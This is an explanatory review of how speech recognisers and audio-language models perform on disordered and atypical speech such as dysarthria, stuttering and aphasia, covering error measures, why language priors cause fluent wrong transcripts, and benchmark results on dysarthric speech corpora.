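# How well speech-driven AI systems handle disordered and atypical speech

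## Atypical speech and the systems that listen to it

Speech-driven AI systems transcribe, summarise, answer or act on spoken language. They include voice assistants, dictation software, automated phone lines and tools that draft doctors' notes. Most rely on automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text. Developers have trained and tuned ASR mainly on fluent speakers, and it makes more mistakes, some of them serious, with people who stutter or slur their words.

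Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I did not take the tablets," and the speech recogniser drops the word "not". A language model then drafts the consultation note from the transcript and records that the patient took the medicine. "I did take the tablets" is a normal English sentence, so a doctor who skims the note has no reason to suspect an error.

Transcription errors can reverse what a patient said. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, mixed background noise into recordings of simulated consultations and ran the clean and noisy versions through the same software. In one consultation, a patient mentions some redness but adds, "I don't see that larger circular rash". The software missed the "don't" in the noisy version, and the note then listed a symptom that the patient had denied. *WER is Unaware* (2025) gives a similar example, in which an eye that is "not painful, just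 a bit gritty" becomes a painful one. Background noise caused the error in the test by Jiang and colleagues, but when a speaker has a speech disorder, the difficulty is in the voice itself and remains in a quiet room.

### What each condition changes

Speech can be atypical in its sounds, timing, word choice or the links between ideas. This distinction matters because a speech recogniser works from sounds and timing, while a language model that receives the transcript works only from the words and the links between them. The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the professional body for speech therapists in the United States, publishes reference pages on several of the conditions below.

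Dysarthria is slurred, weak or imprecise speech caused by impaired control of the speech muscles, with language intact. ASHA's *Dysarthria in Adults* traces it to five systems: breathing, voice, articulation, resonance and prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech). Any of these can be impaired, so two people with the same diagnosis may sound very different. One person may speak quietly in short phrases, another may have a nasal voice and blurred consonants, and a third may talk in short rushes with odd silences between them. Each person's errors tend to follow a consistent pattern, so adapting a recogniser to one speaker with recordings of their speech, known as personalisation, may help.

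Phonological impairment also alters sounds, although the muscles work. The speaker, usually a child, applies a simplifying rule to a whole class of sounds, for example by leaving off final consonants so that "cup" becomes "cu". ASHA's *Speech Sound Disorders* describes a child who might say "door" for shore, sore, chore and tore. A recogniser cannot tell those four words apart by sound, because the child pronounces them the same way. ASHA distinguishes such errors from accent and dialect. For example, "dis" for "this" is a regular feature of African American English, not a disorder.

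People who stutter know what they want to say, but involuntary blocks, prolongations and repetitions interrupt their speech. *J-j-j-just Stutter*, a study by Sridhar and Wu, who both stutter, uses five subtypes of stuttering. Most of the spoken examples here come from ASHA's *Stuttering, Cluttering, and Fluency*.

- Block: the speaker cannot get a sound out, which leaves a silence or a strained, nearly silent pause.
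- Prolongation: "Ssssssssometimes we stay home."
- Sound repetition: "Look at the b-b-boy."
- Word repetition: "Why-why-why did they go there?"
- Interjection: a filler such as "um" or "hmm" in the middle of a phrase.

ASHA's *Characteristics of Typical Disfluency and Stuttering* classifies interjections as typical disfluency, since everyone uses them. But some people who stutter use them to delay a word they expect to get stuck on, or replace that word with an easier one. Stuttering can therefore change which words a person uses even when no stutter is audible.

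Even human listeners confuse stuttering with hesitation. Sridhar and Wu corrected the labels on more than a quarter of the clips in their sample, mostly because the original annotators had mixed up the two. They explain that a small pause with a strained voice is a block, while a long pause in a relaxed voice means the speaker is thinking. Software that measures only silence cannot tell them apart.

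Aphasia is impaired production or understanding of language, most often after a stroke. According to ASHA's *Aphasia*, trouble finding words is nearly universal, and it commonly causes long pauses. People with aphasia may also swap sounds ("wishdasher" for "dishwasher"), swap whole words ("table" for "bed"), or leave out small words such as "of" and "was". Those with fluent forms may speak in easy, well-paced sentences that carry little meaning. A speech recogniser can therefore get every word right and still produce a transcript that misstates what the person wanted. Comprehension often suffers too, especially of fast speech and speech over the telephone, and some people do not notice their own errors. A voice system that reads a request back and asks "Is that correct?" therefore protects these users less than its designers might expect.

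Formal thought disorder is disorganised or impoverished speech that clinicians see mainly in psychosis. Kircher, Stein and Nagels (2021), in *Differences in single positive formal thought disorder symptoms*, divide it into positive forms, such as derailment (sliding from one topic to another with little connection) and invented words, and negative forms, such as saying very little. A patient asked about sleep might start with the bed, move on to the shop that sold it and finish with the shopkeeper's brother. Pronunciation can be normal even when the connection between sentences is disrupted.

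Pressured speech, typical of mania, is rapid and hard to interrupt. *Clinical neuropsychological characteristics of bipolar disorder* notes that the speaker often jumps quickly between subjects, and Degerman (2025), in *Silence as epistemic agency in mania*, writes that people may feel unable to control when and how much they talk. Pressured speech is not exclusive to mania. Kircher and colleagues compared 16 patients with schizophrenia and 16 with mania, matched for age, verbal IQ and overall severity of positive thought disorder. They found no significant difference in pressured speech, but the manic group scored somewhat higher, and a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

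| Condition | Sound | Timing | Word choice | Links between ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Phonological impairment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Stuttering | Partly: repeated or stretched sounds | Yes | Sometimes, through avoidance | No |
| Aphasia | Sometimes | Often: halting, long pauses | Yes | Often, through broken grammar |
| Formal thought disorder | No | Sometimes: slowed or sparse | Sometimes: invented words | Yes |
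| Pressured speech | Little | Yes: fast, few pauses | Little | Often |

A patient can have more than one speech or language disorder. A stroke, for example, can cause both dysarthria and aphasia. In *Clinical Characteristics of Formal Thought Disorder in Schizophrenia*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2018) compared 82 patients with thought disorder to 80 without it, and those with it also scored higher on dysarthria, abnormal syntax and word errors.

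### Two designs: the cascade and the audio-language model

In a cascade, a speech recogniser passes text to a language model, which summarises, answers or acts. A cascaded voice agent works in five stages.

1. Speech detection separates speech from silence and background noise.
2. Endpointing decides that the speaker has finished. The simplest method is to wait for a silence of a set length.
3. Recognition converts the audio into text.
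4. A language model interprets the text and decides on a response.
5. The output stage delivers the result, such as a spoken reply, a written note or an action like booking an appointment.

An AI scribe records a clinical consultation and drafts the note. It doesn't take part in the conversation, so it doesn't have to judge when to speak. The pipeline that Jiang and colleagues tested cut the audio into 30-second windows, transcribed it with OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper, and gave the transcript to the language model Qwen3, which filled in a structured record, including an urgency rating.

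Each stage inherits the mistakes of the one before it and has its own difficulties with atypical speech, which the next section explains. Users notice endpointing most directly. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) point out in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* that an agent can respond quickly and still interrupt a hesitation. Pressured speech creates the opposite problem, because a system that waits for silence may wait a long time. Newer endpointing methods also use the meaning of the words so far to judge whether the sentence is complete. That should help with a block in mid-sentence, but it may help less with aphasia, where a finished remark can look grammatically unfinished.

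Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, distinguish the end of speech from the "commitment boundary", the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that the system can execute. Where designers put that boundary matters a great deal to a speaker who says "Cancel my, my, my..." and needs four more seconds to reach "reminder".

In a cascaded system, the language model usually receives only a plain-text transcript from the speech recogniser. The transcript leaves out slurring, strain, pace and the length of pauses, and it does not show how uncertain each word was. Xu and colleagues describe some earlier dialogue systems that passed on several possible transcriptions of the audio. Such a system could in principle have kept "did not take" as an alternative to "did take".

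An audio-language model is a large language model that takes audio directly, without a separate transcription step. It can retain cues that a transcript would discard, and it removes a step at which a word can be permanently lost. However, it may produce no intermediate text to check, whereas a cascade leaves a transcript that a clinician or engineer can compare with the recording. The two designs overlap in practice. Some audio-language models generate an internal text stream alongside the audio, and some products use an audio model for conversation and a text model behind it to carry out tasks. Audio-language models can also serve as plain transcribers. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2026) compared four conventional recognisers, including Whisper, with four multimodal models from OpenAI and Google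 on the same transcription task.

### Counting errors, and against which text

The standard measure of a recogniser is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the machine's transcript with a human reference transcript and counts the smallest set of changes that turns one into the other:

WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

S is the number of substituted words, D the number of deleted words, I the number of inserted words, and N the number of words in the reference. Because a recogniser can insert any number of words, the rate can exceed 100%. If a speaker says only "no" and the transcript reads "oh no no", it has two insertions for one reference word, so the WER is 200%.

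If a patient says "I did not take the tablets" and the recogniser produces "I did take the tablets", the transcript has one deletion in six words. The word error rate (WER) is 16.7%, and the meaning is reversed. Dropping "the" instead would give the same WER but preserve the meaning. The problem is harder to detect when WER is calculated over a whole consultation. If the consultation has 1,500 words, the missing "not" adds less than 0.07 percentage points. Researchers have proposed measures that take meaning into account, and a later section compares them.

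The choice of reference transcript is a second complication with atypical speech. A verbatim transcript keeps repetitions, fillers and part-words, while an intended transcript removes them to give what the speaker meant to say. Sridhar and Wu, who call the intended version "semantic", wrote both for every clip. One speaker's verbatim line is "when when are you guys getting", and the intended line is "when are you guys getting". A recogniser that outputs the intended line scores 0% against the intended reference and 16.7% against the verbatim one (one deletion in six words). That is the same score as the tablets error, for a transcript that many users would call perfect. A recogniser that keeps the repetition scores 0% against the verbatim reference and 20% against the intended one. A WER for stuttered speech therefore means little unless the reader knows which reference the researchers used.

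Whether the verbatim or the intended transcript is the better reference depends on its use. Someone who dictates an email probably wants the intended text. Sridhar and Wu argue that verbatim transcripts give people who stutter a say in how their speech appears on the page, and therapists need them to analyse speech patterns. In psychiatry the disfluent version may itself be the evidence, and some rating scales for thought disorder use verbatim transcripts. An intended transcript also requires someone to know what the speaker meant. A transcriber can be fairly confident that "wishdasher" means "dishwasher", but an invented word in the middle of a derailed answer may have no intended version.

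### Who speaks this way, and where they meet these systems

Stuttering has the most settled prevalence figures. *Quick Statistics About Voice, Speech, Language*, from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders (NIDCD), reports that more than 3 million Americans, about 1%, stutter. ASHA gives rates of 2.73% for children aged three to five and 0.81% for adults over 20. The adult figure includes 0.28% who stutter covertly, hiding it by avoidance, and studies that recruit people by the sound of their speech will tend to miss them.

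NIDCD estimates that about 2 million people in the United States have aphasia, while ASHA gives a range of 2 to 4 million. Roughly a quarter to a half of strokes cause it, and the risk rises with age. After a first ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked blood vessel), 15% of people under 65 have aphasia, compared with 43% of those aged 85 and over.

Estimates of how common dysarthria is depend heavily on the cause. ASHA gives ranges of 44–88% of people with Parkinson's disease, 40–51% with multiple sclerosis, 22–58% with acute stroke and 30–86% in the earlier stages of traumatic brain injury. Some stroke patients recover. *Stroke-associated dysarthria* cites British figures showing that about half of patients have dysarthria in the acute phase and 27% over the following six months. For the whole population, Alsayegh and Masood give 170 people per 100,000. That looks low, because NIDCD's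 aphasia count works out at around 600 per 100,000, stroke causes aphasia and dysarthria at broadly similar rates, and dysarthria has many other common causes. Recovery may explain part of the gap, but undercounting seems likely too.

According to NIDCD, speech sound disorders, which include phonological impairment, affect 8–9% of young children. Estimates for school-age children range from 2.3% to 24.6%, mainly because definitions are inconsistent. Some errors persist in 1–2% of older children and adults. Formal thought disorder and pressured speech are hard to count in the same way because they come and go with episodes of illness and clinicians rate their severity on scales.

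Many of these people now encounter speech-driven systems whether they choose to or not. Phones, cars and smart-home devices take voice commands, and for some people with motor impairments voice is the most practical or only way to control a device. Cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (a progressive disease of the motor nerves) can weaken both the hands and the speech muscles, so voice control often works worst for the people who would benefit most from it. Companies put automated menus on their phone lines, where a person with aphasia has no face or text to help with comprehension. In clinics, the doctor or hospital decides whether an AI scribe records the visit.

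Mental-health monitoring differs because the software is meant to detect the atypical speech pattern. *The Role of Selected Speech Signal Characteristics* starts from the observation that people in mania do not pause, and uses counts of short, medium and long pauses to help tell unipolar from bipolar disorder. *Multimodal observable cues in mood, anxiety, and borderline personality disorders*, a review meant to inform AI tools, reports slower speech and longer pauses in depression and higher pitch in mania. A monitoring app that kept only a cleaned-up transcript would lose these signs.

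Personalisation could help in several of these settings, but the people who install the software can seldom do it. Alsayegh and Masood observe that clinical and assistive services usually run commercial recognisers without adapting them, because collecting recordings from each user is often impractical or burdensome for the user. When a person with severe dysarthria first speaks to such a recogniser, it relies entirely on what it learned from other people's voices.

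## Why speech recognisers fail on atypical speech

A speech recogniser identifies words using the sound in the recording and what it learned in training about which word sequences are common. When speech is clear and fluent, the sound is enough to identify most words. When speech is slurred, broken up or very quiet, the recogniser relies more on which word sequences are common, so many of its errors on atypical speech look like ordinary sentences.

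### Acoustic evidence and the language prior

Engineers traditionally describe this combination with Bayes' rule. In the version that McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020) give in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, X is the audio and W is a candidate sequence of words:

P(W | X) = p(X | W) × P(W) / p(X)

The term p(X | W) is the acoustic evidence: how probable this audio would be if the speaker had said W. P(W) is the language prior: how probable W is as a piece of text, whatever the audio. Since p(X) is the same for every candidate, the recogniser can leave it out:

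chosen text = the W that maximises p(X | W) × P(W)

Suppose someone says "white lice" where most people would say "white rice", and the prior makes "rice" 1,000 times as likely. If the speaker's "l" is crisp, the audio might fit "lice" 10,000 times better, which makes "lice" ten times as likely overall. If the "l" is slurred and the audio fits "lice" only twice as well, "rice" is 500 times as likely overall, and the recogniser produces a fluent but wrong transcript.

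Falling back on the prior is sensible when the sound is ambiguous, and *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) notes that human listeners do the same. It goes wrong when the speaker says something unusual. McDermott and colleagues also show that a stronger prior is not always better. They took a Google recogniser trained on YouTube audio and tested it on voice searches, replacing its YouTube prior with one built from search transcripts and varying the strength of the replacement. WER on their tuning set was 18.0% with no replacement, 13.1% at half strength and 16.3% at full strength.

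A recogniser's prior over word sequences can also fit a speaker badly. McDermott and colleagues found that, on voice searches, a language model trained on YouTube transcripts had a perplexity of 36.5, while one trained on searches had a perplexity of 11.1. Lower perplexity means the model predicts new text better. People with aphasia or thought disorder produce word sequences that are rare in any training text, so a similar mismatch is likely for them even when their pronunciation is clear.

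Most current recognisers have no separate language prior that a developer could weaken. In an end-to-end model such as Whisper, an encoder converts the audio into internal representations, and a decoder writes the text piece by piece, using both the audio and the text so far. The decoder still learns a language prior from its training transcripts. *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020) approximates this prior by setting the acoustic input to zero and recording what the network predicts.

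### When the prior overrides the sound

The "white lice" example comes from *Beyond Transcription* (2025), in which Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues generated 700 synthetic sentences, each with an unexpected word that sounds like a more likely one. Whisper wrote the more likely word in 153 of them (22%). Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model that attaches a larger language model to Whisper's encoder, did so in 251 (36%).

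To locate the bias, the researchers reran each misrecognised sentence, replacing one component's activity with activity recorded while the model processed white noise. For 136 of Whisper's 153 errors, at least one replacement restored the spoken word, and replacements in the encoder alone did so for 130. The encoder, which engineers usually regard as purely acoustic, is therefore also biased towards likely text. The researchers wrote the sentences to provoke errors, so 22% does not estimate the rate in ordinary conversation.

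The researchers also fed Whisper's decoder unfinished representations from the middle of the encoder, which roughly imitates weak acoustic evidence. Some transcripts began correctly and then continued with invented words. Whisper transcribed a recording that starts "Yes, I need repose" as "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom".

Weak acoustic evidence does not always lead to fluent text, though. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, bypassed the last encoder block in two recognisers of a different design from Whisper. Most transcripts then lost all resemblance to the reference, but an automated judge found no fluent invention in 354 sampled outputs from this and related tests. One model produced garbled fragments and the other repeated itself. Losing track of the audio is thus necessary but not sufficient for a transcription hallucination (text that corresponds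 to nothing in the audio). A plausible second requirement is a decoder with a strong enough prior to keep producing fluent text without acoustic evidence.

A larger language model does not necessarily make a speech recogniser invent more text. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) compared nine recognisers on recordings of varied speakers, first with clean audio and then with 30% of the audio blanked out.

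| Recogniser | Language prior | WER, clean | WER, 30% blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | None | 32.2% | 58.9% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 7.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Full pretrained language model | 4.7% | 33.9% |

Ginjala and colleagues tested speech recognisers on accented speech and damaged recordings. The recogniser without a language prior did worst in both conditions. With audio missing, Whisper fell into repetition loops, while the systems with a pretrained language model inserted 38 times fewer words. The researchers attribute the difference in robustness more to how heavily each system compresses the audio than to the size of its language model. They did not test disordered speech, so the result may not apply to it.

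Some pipelines add another prior after recognition by asking a language model to correct the transcript. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash correct its own draft transcripts. It introduced errors into 13–32% of the transcripts that were already correct when it had only the text, and into 1–3% when it also had the audio. The prompts also differed, so the audio may not explain the whole gap.

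Prompts can also affect an audio-language model's transcripts. In *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026), giving one model the speaker's diagnosis raised the share of clips with a word error rate above 100% from 3.9% to 17.5%. Some outputs in the study looped through disfluencies described in the clinical profile. The diagnosis helped another model, mainly by stopping it from opening its transcripts with a stock phrase.

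Whisper's confidence scores are a poor way to detect its hallucinations. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on three of those scores and reached an F1 of only 23.6% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect). A detector that used the decoder's internal states reached 65.5%. The hallucinations that every method missed were almost all single small words such as "was".

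### Distorted consonants and vowels

Muthu, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Speech Condition Effects in Dysarthric ASR*, examined how much information about individual speech sounds a recogniser retains when the speaker has dysarthria. They trained probes on Whisper-small, a recogniser with a 12-layer encoder, without changing the recogniser. Each probe is a small classifier that tries to predict a property of the speech from the activity of one layer. The speech came from a 133-hour Mandarin corpus of 44 speakers. For each recording, they generated two synthetic versions of the sentence, one imitating the speaker's voice and one in a neutral voice.

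| Measure | Dysarthric speech | Synthetic, imitating the speaker | Synthetic, neutral voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character error rate of Whisper-small | 90.0% | 36.5% | 29.6% |
| Errors in recovering speech sounds, last layer | 66% | 26% | 4% |
| Best F1 for finding where sounds begin and end | 33% | 44% | 59% |

The probes were trained on dysarthric recordings but recovered far more from synthetic speech, which was not in their training data, so unfamiliarity with dysarthria cannot explain the gap. The encoder gives the decoder an imprecise record of which sounds occurred and where one ended and the next began, so the decoder should rely mostly on its prior.

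The study then tested which encoder layers to adapt for dysarthric speech. Fine-tuning small add-on modules in all 12 layers cut the character error rate to 64.4%. The rate was 68.6% when only layer 7 was adapted and 80.4% when only layer 12 was, which suggests that the most useful changes are in the middle layers, where information about speech sounds forms. Results varied by 7 or 8 points between training runs, so the exact ranking of neighbouring layers means little.

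The comparison also includes no healthy human speakers, and neutral synthetic speech is unusually clean, so part of the gap may come from the difference between human and machine voices. The labels for sound boundaries came from software developed mainly on typical speech, which may have lowered the dysarthric boundary score. The study covers only one small model and one language, in which tone causes additional errors.

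Training might teach a system to ignore dysarthria if the condition only added a distortion to normal speech. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*. Their system sorts each 20-millisecond slice of audio into one of a fixed set of learned sound categories, or speech tokens, and a second network turns the sequence into words. During training, they penalised the system whenever the mix of categories in a dysarthric recording differed from the mix for a healthy speaker saying the same thing.

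On UASpeech, a corpus of isolated words from 16 dysarthric speakers, the average word error rate (WER) fell from 24.3% with ordinary speech tokens to 22.1%. Most of the gain came from training the sorting step together with the recogniser. The penalty reduced WER by 0.4 points on average and by 1.7 points for the least intelligible speakers. Their WER was still 55.9%, compared with 3.6% for the most intelligible speakers. On TORGO, a smaller corpus, the penalty reduced WER by about 0.2 points. Ordinary continuous features trained jointly in the same way did better than the tokens on both corpora (21.0% on UASpeech), so the sorting discards something useful.

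All the test speakers had also supplied training recordings, so speech from new speakers would probably be harder to recognise. The small effect of the penalty suggests that severe dysarthria can merge sounds that healthy speakers keep apart. Only context can distinguish words that sound the same, and a list of isolated words provides none. The penalty is also imprecise, because it compares the overall mix of sounds and ignores their order.

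### Unusual rate and rhythm

Atypical timing causes recognition errors that are partly separate from those caused by pronunciation. *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion of Dysarthric to Healthy Speech for ASR* (2025) describes software that re-times dysarthric speech towards a healthy rhythm before recognition. This consistently lowered the word error rate for speakers with more severe dysarthria, mainly by reducing hallucinations. Changing the voice but not the rhythm did not improve recognition.

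A follow-up, *Unsupervised Rhythm and Voice Conversion to Improve ASR on Dysarthric Speech* (2025), found that the method helped an older type of recogniser trained from scratch. It did not help a Whisper model already fine-tuned on dysarthric speech, probably because fine-tuning had already adapted that model to slow speech. This suggests that suitable training data can largely fix the problem of slow rhythm.

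The evidence on fast speech is thinner. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026), a study of several Indian languages, found more errors at high speaking rates in some languages, but more at low rates in Hindi. Recognisers also did badly on very short utterances, which give them little context. These findings do not come from people in mania, so they support only a weak prediction about pressured speech.

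### Repeated part-words

Whisper writes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed list. Common letter sequences have their own tokens, and the model spells rarer ones from smaller pieces. It can spell a part-word repetition such as "m- moment", but the prior makes such an unusual string unlikely. It cannot spell a silent block or the length of a prolonged sound.

In *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts*, Gulzar, Wagner and colleagues (2025) added two tokens to Whisper's vocabulary. One marks disfluencies and the other marks fluency shaping, a therapy technique in which people who stutter use soft onsets and stretched sounds. They fine-tuned the model on LibriStutter, a set of English audiobook recordings with artificial stutters, and on 1,446 German utterances from therapy sessions.

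| Training | WER, English | WER, German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 31.1% |
| Disfluency token | 24.0% | 24.2% |
| Both tokens | – | 33.5% |
| Disfluency token and a fluency-shaping classifier, trained together | – | 74.3% |
| The same two, trained one after the other | – | 21.4% |

Marking disfluencies improved the transcript, but adding a second token for fluency shaping made German transcripts worse than no training at all. Fluency shaping changes how a whole stretch of speech sounds, which a token placed after a word captures badly. A separate classifier worked better, provided it was trained second.

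Gulzar and colleagues also blame the token list, which they presume reflects mainly English text. It split German words into an average of 0.39 extra pieces each, against 0.11 for English words. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the German speakers stuttered naturally while the English stutters were artificial, and the study has no fluent German speech for comparison. The best German result was also better than the English one, although the English system did not go through the second training stage. The disfluency token shows where a stutter occurred but not its type or length.

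A lack of suitable tokens cannot be the whole explanation. Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger (2026) point out in *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* that Whisper was trained on a mixture of verbatim and intended transcripts, with no indication of which style to use. On disfluent meeting speech, the two most different of ten alternative transcripts typically differed in 15% of their characters, compared with 0% for clean read speech.

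The researchers then added control tokens that request one style or the other and trained only those tokens. On German, the F1 for detecting disfluencies rose from 10% to 79%, although the training speech was English. Because the rest of the model was frozen, it could only improve that much if it already represented the disfluencies internally. So for ordinary hesitations, the main fault is that the output style is unspecified. It is less clear whether the same holds for severe stuttering.

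Repeated words can also make a recogniser loop. Glazer and colleagues report that if a speaker says "hey" ten times, the transcript may contain hundreds. Targeting one of the 640 attention heads in Whisper's decoder suppressed 78% of the repetitions in their test set. Fillers cause a smaller problem. *WhisperD* (2025), a study of people with dementia, found that Whisper often merged an "uh" or "um" with the following word and got that word wrong.

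### Silence and quiet voices

Blocks and word-finding pauses put long silences inside a recording. Ginjala and colleagues imitated this by inserting silence at a random point in each clip. Error rates barely changed for Qwen3 and one other system, but Whisper's rose almost in proportion to the length of the silence. Adding silence equal to a quarter of the clip's length raised a small Whisper model's word error rate 4.2-fold for speakers with African accents but hardly changed it for Canadians. Silence seems to cause the most trouble when the voice is already unfamiliar to the model, so people who both pause and slur may be especially affected.

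Whisper's internal activity distinguishes speech from silence and noise, even when Whisper transcribes the silence or noise as words. Glazer and colleagues trained a simple probe on that activity, and it separated such clips from speech without error.

Filtering out silence before recognition risks losing speech too. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) tested nine dictation set-ups, and one based on Whisper produced text on every clip that contained no speech. Another, which had a speech detector in front, had a WER of 61.1% on whispered speech even with the detector off, and almost all the errors were missing words. A set-up that cut the audio at the speaker's pauses missed only 1.8% of whispered words, but cutting at pauses could split a sentence, or even a word, when a speaker blocks in the middle of it. *WhisperD* reports empty transcripts for people with dementia who spoke quietly. In a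 live conversation, endpointing (detecting when the speaker has finished) can also cut the speaker off, as the tests of stuttered speech show.

### Scarce training data

Speech recognisers have little dysarthric speech to train on. The original Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used one of the larger dysarthric collections, the Speech Accessibility Project, and had 175 hours from 211 people, all with Parkinson's disease. TORGO has eight dysarthric speakers. Wang and colleagues note that the physical disabilities often accompanying dysarthria make recording sessions difficult, so the shortage is hard to fix.

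The existing data is also narrow. Two-thirds of the Speech Accessibility Project recordings that Singh and colleagues used are commands for digital assistants, and 11% are spontaneous speech, the kind a doctor hears. After fine-tuning, WER was 7.9% on commands and 19.3% on spontaneous speech. The same model had a WER of 10.7% on new speakers with Parkinson's disease and 39.6% on TORGO, whose speakers have cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. TORGO also differs in its recordings and range of severity, so the speakers' conditions alone may not explain the higher WER.

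More training data should help most when speech is unfamiliar but consistent, as with a slow rhythm or a regular substitution of one sound for another. It should help less when a speaker pronounces different sounds the same way. The system got more than half the words wrong for the least intelligible UASpeech speakers, even though the training set included recordings of them.

### Which component each condition should strain

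The predictions below follow from these mechanisms. The predictions for dysarthria and stuttering are based mostly on recordings of people with those conditions. The others are less certain because they extrapolate from healthy speakers, damaged audio or descriptions of each condition.

| Condition | Component under most strain | Reason | Errors to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria | Encoder | Sounds merge and their boundaries blur | Plausible wrong words; loops or invented text in severe cases |
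| Phonological impairment | Encoder, leaving the choice to the prior | Several words share one pronunciation | The commonest of the possible words |
| Stuttering | Endpointing and decoder | Silent blocks; part-words with no settled written form | Cut-off sentences; repetitions dropped or multiplied |
| Aphasia | Speech detection and decoder | Long pauses; unexpected or malformed words | Text invented during pauses; wrong words replaced by likelier ones |
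| Formal thought disorder | Language prior, then the language model that reads the transcript | Clear sounds in improbable sequences | Few errors overall, but invented words and odd phrases made ordinary |
| Pressured speech | Endpointing, and possibly the encoder | Few pauses; shortened sounds | Late responses; small words lost |

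## Tests on recorded dysarthric speech

Researchers can check these predictions most directly for dysarthria, because they have recordings with a transcript for every sentence. Commercial services now transcribe mild dysarthria almost as well as typical speech, but they still get more than half the words wrong when the dysarthria is severe. Training a recogniser on many dysarthric speakers can halve its errors. Training it on one person's voice can reduce errors far more, but that person has to make the recordings.

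### Eight commercial services on TORGO

In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services, all on default settings, with recordings from the TORGO collection. The conventional recognisers were AssemblyAI, OpenAI's Whisper, and the general and medical versions of Deepgram's Nova-3. The audio-language models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test used 732 utterances of three or more words from TORGO's eight dysarthric speakers, recorded with a head-mounted microphone.

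| Severity | Speakers | Utterances | Lowest WER | Highest WER | Utterances with no errors | Utterances with WER of 100% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 195 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 253 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 4 | 284 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 9.9% | 27.8% |

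The last two columns pool all eight services. A person with severe dysarthria would get a perfect line about one time in ten and a worthless one more than one time in four, so even correct output would be hard to trust. Results varied widely among people with the same severity label. Averaged over the services, WER was 49.3% for one man in the severe group and 77.5% for another.

Some of the wrong transcripts were fluent. GPT-4o transcribed "The misguided souls have lost their way" as "The soldiers have lost." It also produced non-English output for 38 of the 284 severe utterances, including something like Welsh for "Usually minus several buttons." Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence. Alsayegh and Masood capped each utterance's WER at 100%. Without the cap, that one output would have added more than 170 percentage points to the model's average WER for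 severe speech.

Deepgram's medical version did slightly worse than its general version on moderate dysarthria (23.8% against 21.8%) and no better on severe dysarthria, although a hospital might expect it to be the safer choice. A larger medical vocabulary does not help a recogniser identify blurred consonants.

The researchers then tried three prompts for a verbatim English transcript on the audio-language models. On severely dysarthric speech, the prompts cut GPT-4o's WER from 60.1% to between 52.9% and 54.5%, and GPT-4o Mini's from 66.0% to about 55%. Most of the gain seems to come from keeping the output in English, since foreign-language outputs fell to 11 or fewer per prompt. One prompt also included an instruction not to guess at unclear words, which made no consistent difference.

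Prompting did not reliably help the Gemini models. The longest prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's WER on moderate dysarthria from 22.5% to 27.1%. It halved Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on mild speech but slightly increased them on severe speech. Even with its best prompt, GPT-4o did no better on severe speech than AssemblyAI did without one.

The test had only eight speakers, and it left out one- and two-word utterances such as "yes" and "stop", which matter a great deal for controlling a device. TORGO has also been public since 2012, so a developer could have trained a commercial system on it, which would make the scores too good.

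OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models, but newer recognisers are not always better at dysarthric speech. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* ranks 25 recent systems, tested without adaptation, on 11,218 clips from the Speech Accessibility Project. The best, Qwen3-ASR (2026), had a WER of 13.4%, while Whisper-large-v3 (2023) had 14.4%. *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups* (Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg, 2026) found that companies' updates to their recognisers do not always improve results or narrow the gaps between groups of speakers.

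### The Speech Accessibility Project challenges

The Speech Accessibility Project, based at the University of Illinois, collects recordings on a much larger scale. For a 2025 competition it supplied about 415 hours of speech from 524 people with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a stroke. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly strict test. Teams trained their systems on speech from 369 people, and the organisers ranked them on speech from 50 others, scoring only sentences whose text did not appear in the training data.

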